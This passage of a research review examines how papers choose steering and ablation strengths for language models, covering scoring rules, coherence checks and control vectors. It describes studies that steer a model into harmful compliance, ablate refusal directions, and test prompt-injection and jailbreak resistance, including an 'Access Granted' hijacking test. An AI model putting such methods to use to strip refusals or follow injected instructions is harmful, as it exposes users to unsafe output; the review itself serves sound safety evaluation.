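Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a large benchmark for steering models towards hundreds of concepts. They cite a 2024 post, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, for the complaint that earlier benchmarks tested only a few methods, and at toy scale. AxBench chooses strengths as follows:

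1. Give the vector a length of one. For most methods, multiply it by the concept's largest activation, meaning the strongest response along that direction in a set of evaluation texts. Then multiply by a steering factor. A factor of 1 pushes about as far as the strongest natural example of the concept.
2. For each concept, draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary user requests. Generate an answer of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each of 14 factors.
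3. Have GPT-4o mini rate every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent.
4. Combine the three ratings into one score.
5. Pick the factor with the best score on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

With 500 concepts, this comes to 70,000 answers for each method at each layer. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f):

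score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 2, and ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero. For example, a fluent, relevant answer without the concept is rated 0, 2 and 2, so it scores 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. This stops the procedure from choosing a strength so low that it has no effect or so high that the answer is nonsense.

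Sample answers show how narrow the useful range of steering factors can be. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to explain natural selection while steering it towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences with a vector they had trained. At a factor of 0.2, the model explained the topic with a playground analogy, but the judge found the steered concept absent. At 1.0, it wrote about a vibrant meadow and still discussed evolution. At 1.2, it described picnics and laughter without mentioning natural selection.

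Splitting the instructions keeps luck from inflating the reported score, but five coarsely rated answers are still too few to choose reliably among 14 factors. A poor choice lowers the held-out score, so AxBench probably understates how well each method could do with better tuning. Averaging over 500 concepts removes much of the noise but doesn't correct this underestimate.

Choosing a factor for each concept makes sense, since Fan and colleagues found that the usable range differs between concepts. But the resulting score is for a method retuned for every concept, so someone who wants one fixed setting should expect a lower score.

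Wu and colleagues tested two fixed layers per model rather than searching over layers. In Gemma 2 9B, plain difference-of-averages steering scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Its average over both models was 0.239, compared with 0.543 for their trained vector and 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of steering's poor results in studies like this one to weak training data and the choice of layer. The twofold difference between the two layers gives their explanation some support, but even the better layer scored far below prompting.

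The range of factors is a less likely cause. For every method, answers became less relevant to the instruction as the factor rose, so the range included factors large enough to make answers worse. The choice of unit also made little difference. Wu and colleagues recalculated the largest activation in another way for features from sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to split activations into recognisable topics), and the average score fell only from 0.165 to 0.152.

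They also tried clamping those features, which means setting a feature to a chosen value instead of adding to it. They list the 14 factors they tested, which range from 0.4 to 100. Small factors behaved much like large ones, increasing the presence of the concept and making answers less relevant, so a low clamping factor isn't necessarily a weak intervention.

### Eleven papers compared

The table lists these papers with six from earlier in the report. The eleven papers are a hand-picked sample, so the counts apply only to them. A dash means the entry is unknown.

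| Source | Unit of strength | Values tried | Layers | How the authors chose | Any pick at an edge? | Failing end shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Largest natural activation | 14 factors | 2 per model, fixed | Best combined score on half the prompts, per concept | — | Yes |
| Ghasemi and colleagues, for CAA | Difference between averages | Search from 1 to 32 | Searched | Largest value above a coherence floor | — | Yes |
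| Cui and Chen | Difference between averages | About 15, from 0.25 to 32 | 18 | Best accuracy on validation data | Yes | Yes |
| Herbster and colleagues | Different for each method | 5 to 7 per method | All 80 or 64 | Highest trait score above a coherence floor | Yes | For the simplest method |
| Xenos and colleagues | Fraction of each token's length | One grid for all methods | 1 per model, fixed | Best score in cross-validation, per concept | — | — |
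| Kelkar and colleagues | Multiple of a length-one vector | 50 to 500 or 500 to 5,000, both signs | — | Largest difference from random vectors | Yes | In one case |
| *Typhoon* | Fraction of the layer's average length | 8, from 0.05 to 0.5 | 28 | — | — | — |
| *On the Limits of Steering Vectors* | — | 1 to 5, then steps of 0.1 | — | Strongest trait with coherence of at least 75 | — | — |
| *Authority Bias* | — | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 3 | Strongest result | — | — |
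| *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* | — | A list for each model | — | Strongest value at which 75% of outputs pass a text check | — | — |
| Anthropic (2024) | Largest natural activation | 9, from −20 to 20 | — | No single value chosen | None | Yes |

Only Kelkar and colleagues and Anthropic are listed with both positive and negative values. Negative values are a useful check because reversing a vector that controls a behaviour should weaken that behaviour. If the score rises in both directions, the cause is more likely to be general damage to the model or scoring errors by the judge.

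Some ranges have no particular justification. That did little harm in Anthropic's study because the range was wide enough for accuracy to collapse at both ends. An arbitrary range is a bigger problem when the model still works at every strength in it.

Other settings come from earlier work. Xenos and colleagues fix one layer per model, citing earlier findings that the same layers work for many behaviours. Ghasemi and colleagues took their calibration procedure from the paper that introduced K-Steering. In a side experiment on Llama 3 8B, they ran a competing method at layer 14, which its developers had selected for Llama 3.1 8B. Herbster and colleagues reuse each method's range across honesty, compassion and toxicity, and argue that each trait doesn't need a new range. Reusing settings saves compute and is reasonable as long as someone checks that the best value still falls inside the range.

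Cui and Chen ran the fullest grid, with 18 layers and about 15 strengths for each task. They chose the combination with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on separate test data. Their plots for all 15 behaviour tasks show the accuracy at whichever layer did best for each strength. This makes the curve look better than it would for a single fixed layer, where accuracy could drop much more sharply.

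Six of the eleven papers consider some measure of text quality when choosing the strength, but their standards differ a lot. Herbster and colleagues require 90 percent of the coherence of an unsteered model with a good system prompt. Xenos and colleagues require 85 percent for both fluency and relevance to the prompt on two of their four benchmarks, and they also report results at other thresholds. Ghasemi and colleagues accept a coherence of about 50.

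Requiring a minimum score on one measure does not prevent losses on others. Herbster and colleagues' simplest method met the coherence requirement, but at the chosen strengths it lowered scores on all three of their general ability tests.

Papers also differ in the data they use to choose the strength. Herbster and colleagues seem to have chosen their settings on the same prompts they report in their main comparison, which would inflate those scores somewhat. They then applied the honesty vector to other tests, including MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure. Their two selective methods raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6 percent to 81.2 and 75.5 percent. A lucky choice of strength can't explain these gains, because they are large and were measured on new data.

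Ghasemi and colleagues used 48 prompts to choose the strength of one competing method, and included those prompts in the 500 on which they reported results. The overlap is less than a tenth of the data, so any bias is probably small, and it would favour the competing method.

### When the best value is at the edge

Three of the eleven papers have at least one chosen value at the edge of the range. This can happen because the range was too short or because the selection rule ignored damage, and the two problems need different remedies. A reader can tell them apart by looking at the quality of the output at the edge.

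Herbster and colleagues' honesty results suggest that the range they tried was too short. For both selective methods, the chosen strength was the largest one tried: 36 for the method that moves tokens to a target and 4 for the one that reflects them. Coherence at those strengths was 87 and 89, above the floor of about 85.5, so their rule left room for higher strengths. The reflecting method reached an honesty score of only 62, compared with 75 for the simplest method, whose best strength fell inside its range. Some of that difference may be because the sweep stopped at 4.

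The results for steering only the response are more suspicious. The two selective methods again reached their largest tested strengths, with honesty at just 42 and coherence at 89 and 91. Herbster and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering generally recovers slightly less of the trait, but they can't tell how much less without trying larger values.

Some evidence points the other way. Herbster and colleagues used the unsteered model, given the good system prompt, to measure how natural the steered text was. For the selective methods, the text was most natural near the chosen strengths, which suggests that much stronger steering might not help. The simplest method also scored only 38 on responses even though its best strength was inside its range, so range alone doesn't explain the weak results. Testing one or two more strengths per method would have settled the question. Still, the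 strengths chosen at the edge of their ranges weaken the argument for reusing ranges, because the ranges that comfortably contained the best values for compassion did not do so for honesty.

In Cui and Chen's sycophancy results, the problem seems to be the selection rule rather than the range. Their search chose strengths of up to 32, the top of the grid, and accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by 21 points on average. On TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test, they report strengths of up to 8, which isn't on their printed list of values, and a fall of 13 points. Extending the grid past 32 would only have risked more damage, because the search selected strengths solely by accuracy on the target task. Kelkar and colleagues' Pacifist vector failed in the same way, ending up at the top of its range and producing loops of text.

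When Cui and Chen limited the strength to 5, the average drop in exam accuracy across the two tasks shrank to 9 percent. They do not report alongside this figure how much of the improvement on the target tasks remained. This omission matters because their headline gain of 34.8 percent is on "alignment", a category made up of only these two tasks. The search that produced this gain could choose strengths far above the value of about 1 that they recommend.

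If the chosen strength is at the edge of the tested range and the output there is still good, researchers should extend the range until the target score falls or output quality reaches the minimum they will accept. If the output is already bad, they should add a quality measure and choose again from the strengths they have tested. A choice at the edge can also be harmless. When the score curve is flat, the highest score may be at the edge by chance, and a lower strength that scores within the margin of error is safer. The range may also end at a natural limit, such as removing all of a direction, which leaves no higher strength to test.

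The lower end of the range also needs checking. When Ghasemi and colleagues ran CAA on pairs of traits in Qwen 2.5 7B at a strength of 1 without calibration, coherence had already fallen to 28.5. A search from 1 to 32 in that setup would have started with incoherent text and tested nothing weaker. The much higher coherence in their main results suggests that the calibrated runs used a different layer or scale.

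### Spacing the values

Dividing a range's largest strength by its smallest nonzero one gives a rough measure of its width. This ratio doesn't depend on the unit, provided that doubling the stated strength doubles the push. It is 128 for Cui and Chen's range, 10 for the *Typhoon* range, and only 5 for Herbster and colleagues' simplest method. A range that narrow is enough if someone already knows roughly where the best value lies, but it is risky for a new model or behaviour.

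A few values can cover a wide range if each is a fixed multiple of the one before. Starting with a push of 1 percent of the activation's length and doubling it gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 percent. The smallest push turns the activation by a barely noticeable angle, and the largest turns it by more than 50 degrees. If the output is fine at 16 percent and broken at 32, the next values to try are between those two.

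Cui and Chen's grid shows why this second step matters. They tested strengths in steps of 0.25 up to 1, then jumped to 4. They recommend a strength of about 1, but the best value could be well above that, in the gap they didn't test.

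## Telling a safety gain from broken output

A sweep of intervention strengths that reaches the breaking point will include results from a broken model, and these can look like the best results on a safety test. Most harm rates measure the share of answers that contain something harmful, so the rate falls when a model produces gibberish or empty answers, just as it would if the model had become better at refusing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which evaluates defences against instructions that attackers hide in the text a model reads, reports the share of empty responses as well as the attack success rate, so readers can check whether empty responses explain a drop in successful attacks.

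### Two sweeps in which broken text looked safe

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered a model to comply with harmful requests. They first fine-tuned a copy of Qwen 3.5 27B to write insecure code, which earlier research had shown can make models harmful in unrelated areas. They then took the average difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same prompts, and added it to the original model as a steering vector. They counted a harmful answer only if a judge model rated its coherence above 50 out of 100.

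| Strength | Coherent answers (of 313) | Coherent and harmful answers (of 313) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 |
| 2 | — | 27 |
| 2.5 | — | 117 |
| 3 | 63 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

Dashes mark values that the paper shows only in a graph. The harmful count is close to zero at both the lowest and highest strengths, but for different reasons. At a strength of 1, the vector is too weak to have much effect, and every answer is coherent. At 5, nearly all the answers are junk. One began with a line break and the markers that normally end a text. Cao and colleagues warn that the fall in harmful answers at high strength does not mean the model has recovered its safe behaviour.

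At strength 3, 40 of the 63 answers that still made sense were harmful. This result is easier to mistake for a safety gain because the harmful count had dropped by two thirds from its peak. The sweep covers one model and steers layers 0 to 15, while the main experiments on that model steer layers 22 to 25, so the peak at strength 2.5 may not carry over to those experiments.

A count of zero harmful answers can also reflect a real safety gain. Cao and colleagues built a vector from a copy of the model trained on secure code and applied it at a strength of 3 in layers 22 to 25. They again found no harmful answers, but this time all 313 answers were coherent.

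*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports a similar case with V-Steer, a safety method that aims to make a model follow the operator's instructions when the user's conflict with them. V-Steer boosts the contribution of the operator's text in selected attention heads and suppresses that of the conflicting text. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 examples per task and suppression fixed at 1, which cancels the conflicting text's contribution in those heads.

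| Boost | Hijacking attempts resisted (%) | Classification score (%) | Average over nine tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 95 | 42.0 |
| 2.5 | 57 | 84 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 75 | 80 | 44.8 |
| 4 | 90 | 27 | 38.7 |

In one hijacking test, the operator forbids the phrase "Access Granted" and the user tells the model to start with it. Any answer without the phrase passes, including nonsense. The paper attributes the high resistance at extreme settings to degenerate text, and the collapse in classification makes that likely, but it gives no coherence score for each setting. Rule-following scores were still about 76 percent at a boost of 4, which seems to count against a complete breakdown. However, nonsense can also obey a rule such as "use no commas". In another experiment, the researchers counted answers that kept repeating the same short phrase. Doing the same at each setting in this test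 would have helped a lot to show whether the resistance came from degenerate text.

The average over tasks peaks at a boost of 3, but it hides losses on individual tasks. Between 2.5 and 3, only the two safety-defence scores improved, while five of the other seven fell. The paper says the average is not enough for choosing a setting, and it took its default boost of 2.5 from a separate validation set. Its text says the sweep ran from 0.5 to 3, but the printed results run from 1.5 to 4. A sweep that ended at 3 would have missed the collapse in classification.

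The choice of layer can break a model's output, just as too much strength can. *AnchorRep* (2026), which tests a defence that alters a model's internal representations, found that applying it at early layers reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model produced garbled text. A check that only searches answers for refusal phrases would not have detected the garbling.

### What to measure at each strength

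At every strength in the sweep, researchers need to measure the target behaviour, coherence, general abilities, over-refusal, and behaviour close to the target. If they measure side effects only at the operating point, they will have chosen that strength without accounting for them.

Even the target behaviour can be hard to measure. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. With the original lettering, steering moved the score towards the intended label by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. They then reassigned the labels to different letters. In one arrangement, steering still moved the score towards the old letter by 3.00 and lowered the score for the intended label by 0.33. A sweep of steering strengths that used only the original lettering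 would therefore have tuned a preference for a letter. They also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests can lead to different conclusions, so a paper about free-text behaviour should measure free text.

Papers need to measure coherence on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *AnchorRep* measures a "benign garble rate", the share of harmless prompts that get gibberish. Its detector combines a trained classifier with simple warning signs, such as a single token making up more than a quarter of the answer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) doesn't need a judge model. It flags an answer that has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or is extremely improbable under the unsteered model. These checks removed about 24 percent of the results at one layer.

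These checks take little compute, but the five-token rule would also flag a short refusal such as "No." The checks can also miss fluent text that ignores the question, so relevance needs its own score. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, answers under steering averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with around 80 and about 88 under prompting.

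*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. It also includes unsafe counterparts, because a model could get a perfect over-refusal score by answering everything. The paper then divides each defence's drop in attack success by its rise in false refusals. On Qwen, a simple reminder in the prompt lowered attack success by 11.7 points for each added point of false refusal. The paper's own layered defence lowered it by only 2.9 points, though it gave more protection overall. Calculating the same ratio between neighbouring strengths in a sweep would show when extra strength adds too little protection to justify the extra false refusals.

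### Coherence and accuracy

If coherence tracked ability closely, researchers could skip the ability tests. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, give a rough idea of how closely the two are linked. They gave Llama 8B and 70B 171 questions from the MMLU exam, three from each subject, and asked for reasoning before the answer. They combined each question with 14 requested behaviours, such as being funny, empathetic or misleading, and compared four conditions:

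- the question alone
- a prompt asking for the behaviour
- Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses features and their strengths automatically
- the prompt and Auto Steer together

Each model produced 9,576 answers, and GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of each answer from 1 to 5. With prompting, the smaller model had an accuracy of 66 percent and an average coherence of 4.6, compared with 46 percent and 2.2 with Auto Steer. The larger model had an accuracy of 87 percent and an average coherence of 4.9 with prompting, compared with 73 percent and 3.9 with Auto Steer.

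Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and correctness was 0.302 for the smaller model and 0.307 for the larger. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were right 30 to 35 percent of the time, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Answers rated 5 were right 70 to 90 percent of the time.

The gap between the top and bottom ratings is large, but a correlation of 0.3 means that coherence accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in correctness. A very low coherence score is therefore good evidence of damage, but a high score doesn't guarantee that abilities are intact. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring, because Sprejer and colleagues marked answers without the required answer tag as wrong, and those answers were often incoherent. They also tested only the tool's default strength, so the results don't show whether coherence or accuracy would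 fail first as strength rises.

### Behaviour close to the target

General ability tests can look fine while steering damages a behaviour closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three properties that a precise intervention should have:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay intact.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact.
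- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also holds up under unusual conditions, such as jailbreaks.

They reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight had some check of general specificity, two checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

For their own test, they steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The related behaviour was refusing requests that really are dangerous. They tried five steering methods at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They chose the strength with the biggest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, so the choice accounted for ordinary harmful requests but not jailbreaks.

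On Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with the harmless requests started at 84 percent and rose by 4 to 10 points, depending on the method. The safety score on plain harmful requests started at 97 percent and changed little for most methods, though one lowered it by 10 points. When jailbreak text was added to such requests, the score started at 55 percent and fell by 19 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a drop of 35 to 55 percent, relative to the starting score. A sweep that tracked only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the damage. They attribute the drop to jailbreaks making the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also affects jailbroken harmful requests.

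Their results for Qwen 2.5 7B seem to include another broken model that scored as safe. One method, a vector trained directly on compliant answers, lost only 5 points of safety under jailbreaks, the least of the five methods, and gained 5 points on plain harmful requests. It would have looked like the best choice on safety alone, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 percent and made the text far less fluent. At least some of the apparent safety probably came from answers too damaged to be harmful.

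A model can also seem less sycophantic because it contradicts users whether or not they are right. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

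### Controls for general disturbance

Any large enough intervention disturbs a model, and this alone may change the score. To check for this, researchers repeat the evaluation with control vectors that should not carry the intended concept.

The usual control is a random vector of equal length. If it works as well as the real one, the size of the push explains the result. But a model can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of equal length may disturb it by very different amounts. For small pushes,

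KL ≈ ½ × F × c²

where KL is the KL divergence between the original and steered probabilities, c is the strength, and F is the model's sensitivity along that direction. In an invented case, suppose F is 9 for the real vector and 1 for a random one. At equal strength, the real vector disturbs the output nine times as much, and the random one needs three times the strength to match it.

Luo and colleagues match controls on KL divergence. They adjust each vector's strength until the divergence, measured on neutral prompts over 16 tokens, lies between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the target behaviour. For an anti-sycophancy vector on Qwen 3 14B, they compared the average effect with that of 320 controls of each of three types. The anti-sycophancy vector's effect was 4.23.

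| Control | How they built it | What beating it rules out | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A direction picked at random | Any equal disturbance would do | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Main activation directions | A random mix of the eight directions in which activations vary most | Any push along the model's most active directions would do | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
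| Random signs | The same example pairs, with the good and bad members swapped at random | The data and the construction method explain the effect | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The random vectors averaged 26.5 percent of the real vector's effect, so disturbing the model in almost any direction could produce roughly a quarter of the gain. The real vector clearly beat the first two types of control, but its p-value against the random-sign control was 0.016, narrowly missing the preset significance threshold of less than 0.01.

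That near miss is hard to interpret because swapping the pairs at random often leaves much of the original direction in place. A quarter of the random-sign vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8. The real direction could be meaningful even if a close copy of it works better, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar such controls are to the vector being tested.

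*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found a much clearer separation between steering and random vectors. Across 109 combinations of settings, steering produced an average gain of 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of equal length. Controls with shuffled labels and controls matched on KL divergence also produced gains close to zero. The 26.5 percent in *SteerCheck* comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, where general disturbance happened to push the score in the desired direction. Researchers can't assume either result will hold for a new behaviour, so they need to measure the random baseline themselves.

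A random vector can also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the task vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the task vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector had an effect of 0.18, but three non-random comparison vectors reached 0.61 to 0.67. If the random vector had been the only control, the Qwen result would have looked specific to the task.

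Controls like these help explain why a score changed, but they can't establish whether the text is usable, as the looping text from Kelkar and colleagues' Pacifist vector showed.

### Combining harm and coherence

Researchers who have measured both harm and coherence still need a rule for choosing a strength, and a common one is a threshold. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tries strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and keeps the highest one at which the incoherence score is no more than 10 percent. Cao and colleagues count only answers that meet two conditions at once, and AxBench uses a harmonic mean. *AlphaSteer* (2025) plots defence success and ability scores as separate curves against strength. Ability stays level as defence success rises under its own method, while the methods it compares against preserve ability only at low strengths.

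These rules can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In the invented sweep, harmful answers fell from 40 percent to zero as the share of readable answers fell from 98 to 4 percent. The table shows the results of applying several rules to this sweep, assuming that every harmful answer is readable.

| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Strength chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmful and readable answers (%) | 40 | 30 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
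| Lowest harmful share among readable answers (%) | 41 | 31 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Fewest harmful answers, with at least 60% readable | 40 | 30 | 14 | 5 | fails | 4 |
| Fewest harmful answers, with at least 95% readable | 40 | 30 | fails | fails | fails | 1 |
| Most harmless and readable answers (%) | 58 | 67 | 79 | 56 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest harmonic mean of harmless and readable shares | 74 | 81 | 89 | 74 | 8 | 2 |

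The measures in the top two rows account for readability but still give the broken model the best score. Cao and colleagues count answers that are both harmful and readable, which works when the goal is to cause harm, since a garbled answer shouldn't count as a success. A study of harm prevention has to count answers that are both harmless and readable. Discarding unreadable answers before calculating the harm rate doesn't fix the problem, because the few that remain at a strength of 8 are all harmless.

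The strength selected by the threshold rule again depends on the floor, so a paper that uses the rule should explain where the floor came from. A strength of 2 scores best on both the joint count and the harmonic mean. A strength of 4 scores slightly worse than no intervention on the joint count, but about the same on the harmonic mean. The joint count includes only answers that have both qualities, whereas a harmonic mean of two overall percentages doesn't require both in the same answer. AxBench avoids this difference by combining the ratings for each answer before averaging.

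Separate curves are the most informative way to present a sweep because they let readers choose the strength, but a paper still needs a rule for choosing its own operating point. None of these rules detects over-refusal if all the prompts are harmful.

### Limits of coherence scores

A judge model's coherence score can measure different things in different papers. Cao and colleagues' rubric also covers relevance to the question, which some papers score separately. Their pass mark of 50 is about as lenient as Ghasemi and colleagues' floor. By default, the study used GPT-4o mini to judge both harm and coherence, so a single error by the judge could affect both scores used in the joint count.

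Few of these judges have been compared with people on the task at hand, and Sprejer and colleagues list the lack of such a comparison among the limits of their study. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic judge with three human raters, who agreed almost perfectly with one another. The judge scored 0.56 on F1, a measure of labelling accuracy on which 1 is perfect, below the minimum of 0.80 they had set. This shows that a model can fail at a judging task that people find easy, but it is not direct evidence against coherence scores, because the labels mainly concerned the content of the answers, such as whether they were true.

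The human ratings also show that a coherence test may catch little at moderate strengths. The raters found 1,367 of 1,368 responses coherent, yet steering did not reliably improve Qwen's factual answers, so passing a coherence test would not have shown that the method worked.

Those responses were also limited to 64 tokens, and almost all hit the limit. The effects of steering can build up as a model writes, so text that is coherent for 64 tokens may start to repeat itself later. Coherence tests should therefore use answers about as long as those users will get.

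A measure that doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the text gives some protection against these errors. Herbster and colleagues calculated the cross-entropy of steered answers on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only the first 50 tokens of each answer because answer lengths differed greatly between conditions. For their simplest method, cross-entropy rose at high strengths as the judge's coherence scores fell, so the two measures agreed. When such a measure and the judge disagree, someone needs to read a sample of the answers.

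## Ablation, where strength is hidden in other choices

Directional ablation removes an activation's entire component along one direction, so papers often present it as having no strength to tune. But the size of the change still depends on how large that component is, where researchers apply the edit, how many directions they remove, and what they put in place of the removed part. Two papers that both report "ablation" may therefore have changed their models by very different amounts.

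### Full removal is not a fixed strength

The missing setting becomes visible if we write the formula with a weight w:

x becomes x − w r(r·x)

With a weight of w = 0.5, the edit removes half of the component, and with w = 1 it removes all of it, which is ordinary ablation. The weight can also exceed 1, and at w = 2 the component keeps its size but changes sign. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a weight like this when it removes bias directions from reward models, which score answers during training.

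As a fraction of the activation's length, the push is

f = w × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the activation and r. If the cosine is 0.05, full ablation moves the activation by 5 percent of its length. If it is 0.5, the same formula moves it by 50 percent.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, worked out what this does at a model's last layer, where no later layer can alter the edit:

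new scores = c × (old scores − w × √d × cos θ × F)

Here d is the number of entries in the activation, and F, which depends only on the direction, is a list with one number per token. The positive number c doesn't affect which token ranks highest. So the direction determines which tokens gain or lose, and w and the cosine determine by how much.

They removed a refusal direction in full from eight models. On Llama 3.2 3B, 86 percent of answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal, while on Gemma 2 9B half of the answers became repetitive text. They attribute both failures to last-layer activations clustering around a shared average far from zero. A direction that partly lines up with this average has a sizeable cosine with every activation, including those for ordinary requests, and less of its length is left to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Lowering w would not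 make the edit more selective, because w scales its effect on both equally.

Dang and Ngo also divided the spread of the score changes by the spread of the model's own scores. The ratio exceeded 1 in six of their 144 runs, all on Gemma 2 9B, and about half of the answers in those runs collapsed. In the other 138 runs, the average collapse rate was 0.6 percent. The threshold may differ for other models, since only Gemma 2 9B exceeded it, but researchers can compute the ratio before generating any text.

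They then tried to remove emotions such as sadness and anger. At w = 1, nominally "full" removal, the judged emotion changed by an average of only 2.9 points. At w = 3, an improved version of the method removed 60 percent of the emotion's words and lowered the judged emotion by 19 points, but it also substantially rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated requests. A paper that stopped at w = 1 would have reported almost no effect and missed the changes to unrelated answers.

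### Where to edit, and how many directions

If researchers remove a direction at only one layer, later layers can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model. The number of "derailed" answers, the behaviour under study, fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the researchers swapped the training and test halves. An edit at a single layer with the same formula and w could have had a much smaller effect.

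The paper also removed a random direction, which changed the wording of most answers but left the behaviour in place. This control is weaker than it looks because, in a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a random direction typically accounts for about 1.6 percent of an activation's length, so removing it barely changes the activation. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount avoids this problem. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) subtracts a bias direction and compares it with a random direction at the same α, so if both vectors have the same length, they change the activation by the same amount. For ablation, researchers would need to match the controls on KL divergence, as Luo and colleagues did for steering.

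The number of removed directions is another strength setting, and debiasing papers sometimes treat it as one. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) plots the tradeoff between fairness and usefulness as the number of directions k grows. Its main results use k = 50 because that value debiased most strongly, a selection rule that ignores any loss of usefulness.

*Dual Debiasing* (2025) presents it as an advantage that users don't have to choose in advance how many dimensions to erase. But the method still uses a threshold, set at 0.05, to decide which dimensions to spare in order to preserve factual gender, such as that of "king". At that setting, it erased 712 to 782 dimensions in each of five layers and spared 12 to 22. This removed at least 99 percent of the measured link to stereotypes, but also 62 to 69 percent of the link to factual gender. Testing a range of thresholds would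 show whether a gentler setting preserves more of it.

### What replaces the removed part

Plain ablation sets the component along r to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and isn't necessarily neutral for the model. Researchers who ablate whole components, such as attention heads, have instead replaced a component's output with its average, its value on a different input, or, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a constant chosen to do the least damage.

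The choice of replacement value can matter a great deal or hardly at all. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the components that seemed to drive a model's predictions. When it replaced those components, its measure of their importance was 81 percent with zeros, 74 percent with averages and 75 percent with resampled values. When it kept them and replaced everything else, 33 percent of predictions survived with zeros, 5 percent with averages and 3 percent with resampled values.

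*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that one reason for such differences is how far a model's average activations are from zero. Zero and average replacement gave nearly identical patterns of damage in five model families whose averages are close to zero, but agreed much less in GPT-2, whose averages are often not close to zero. Average replacement isn't always gentler, since *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero replacement did significantly less damage in image networks.

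For directions, the best-known alternative is affine ablation, which sets the component to a reference value:

x becomes x − r(r·x) + r(r·x₀)

The reference x₀ is the average activation on examples without the behaviour. In an invented example, the component along a bias direction averages 14 on biased answers and 10 on unbiased ones. Plain ablation sets the component to 0 in both groups, which moves the activations by an average of 14 and 10 even though the groups are only 4 apart. Affine ablation sets it to 10 in both, so the biased answers move by an average of 4 and the unbiased ones, on average, stay where they were.

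Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, derived this term by requiring that the average activation along r after the edit match that of examples without the behaviour. They tested it on ten models. In one, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain ablation produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine version produced coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was an undesirably strong intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2. They give only one pair of sample answers to illustrate the collapse, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

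Marshall and colleagues chose the layer by looking at the results. They found that a poor choice either had no effect or produced nonsense, as happens when strength is set too low or too high.

Ablation can still do harm when it uses the reference value. Dang and Ngo applied the affine correction at the last layer, whereas Marshall and colleagues applied it near the middle of the model. On the three models whose directions overlapped most with the shared average, the share of ordinary answers it changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with Dang and Ngo's own correction, which removes the overlap from the direction itself.

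### SteeringSafety's grid and filter

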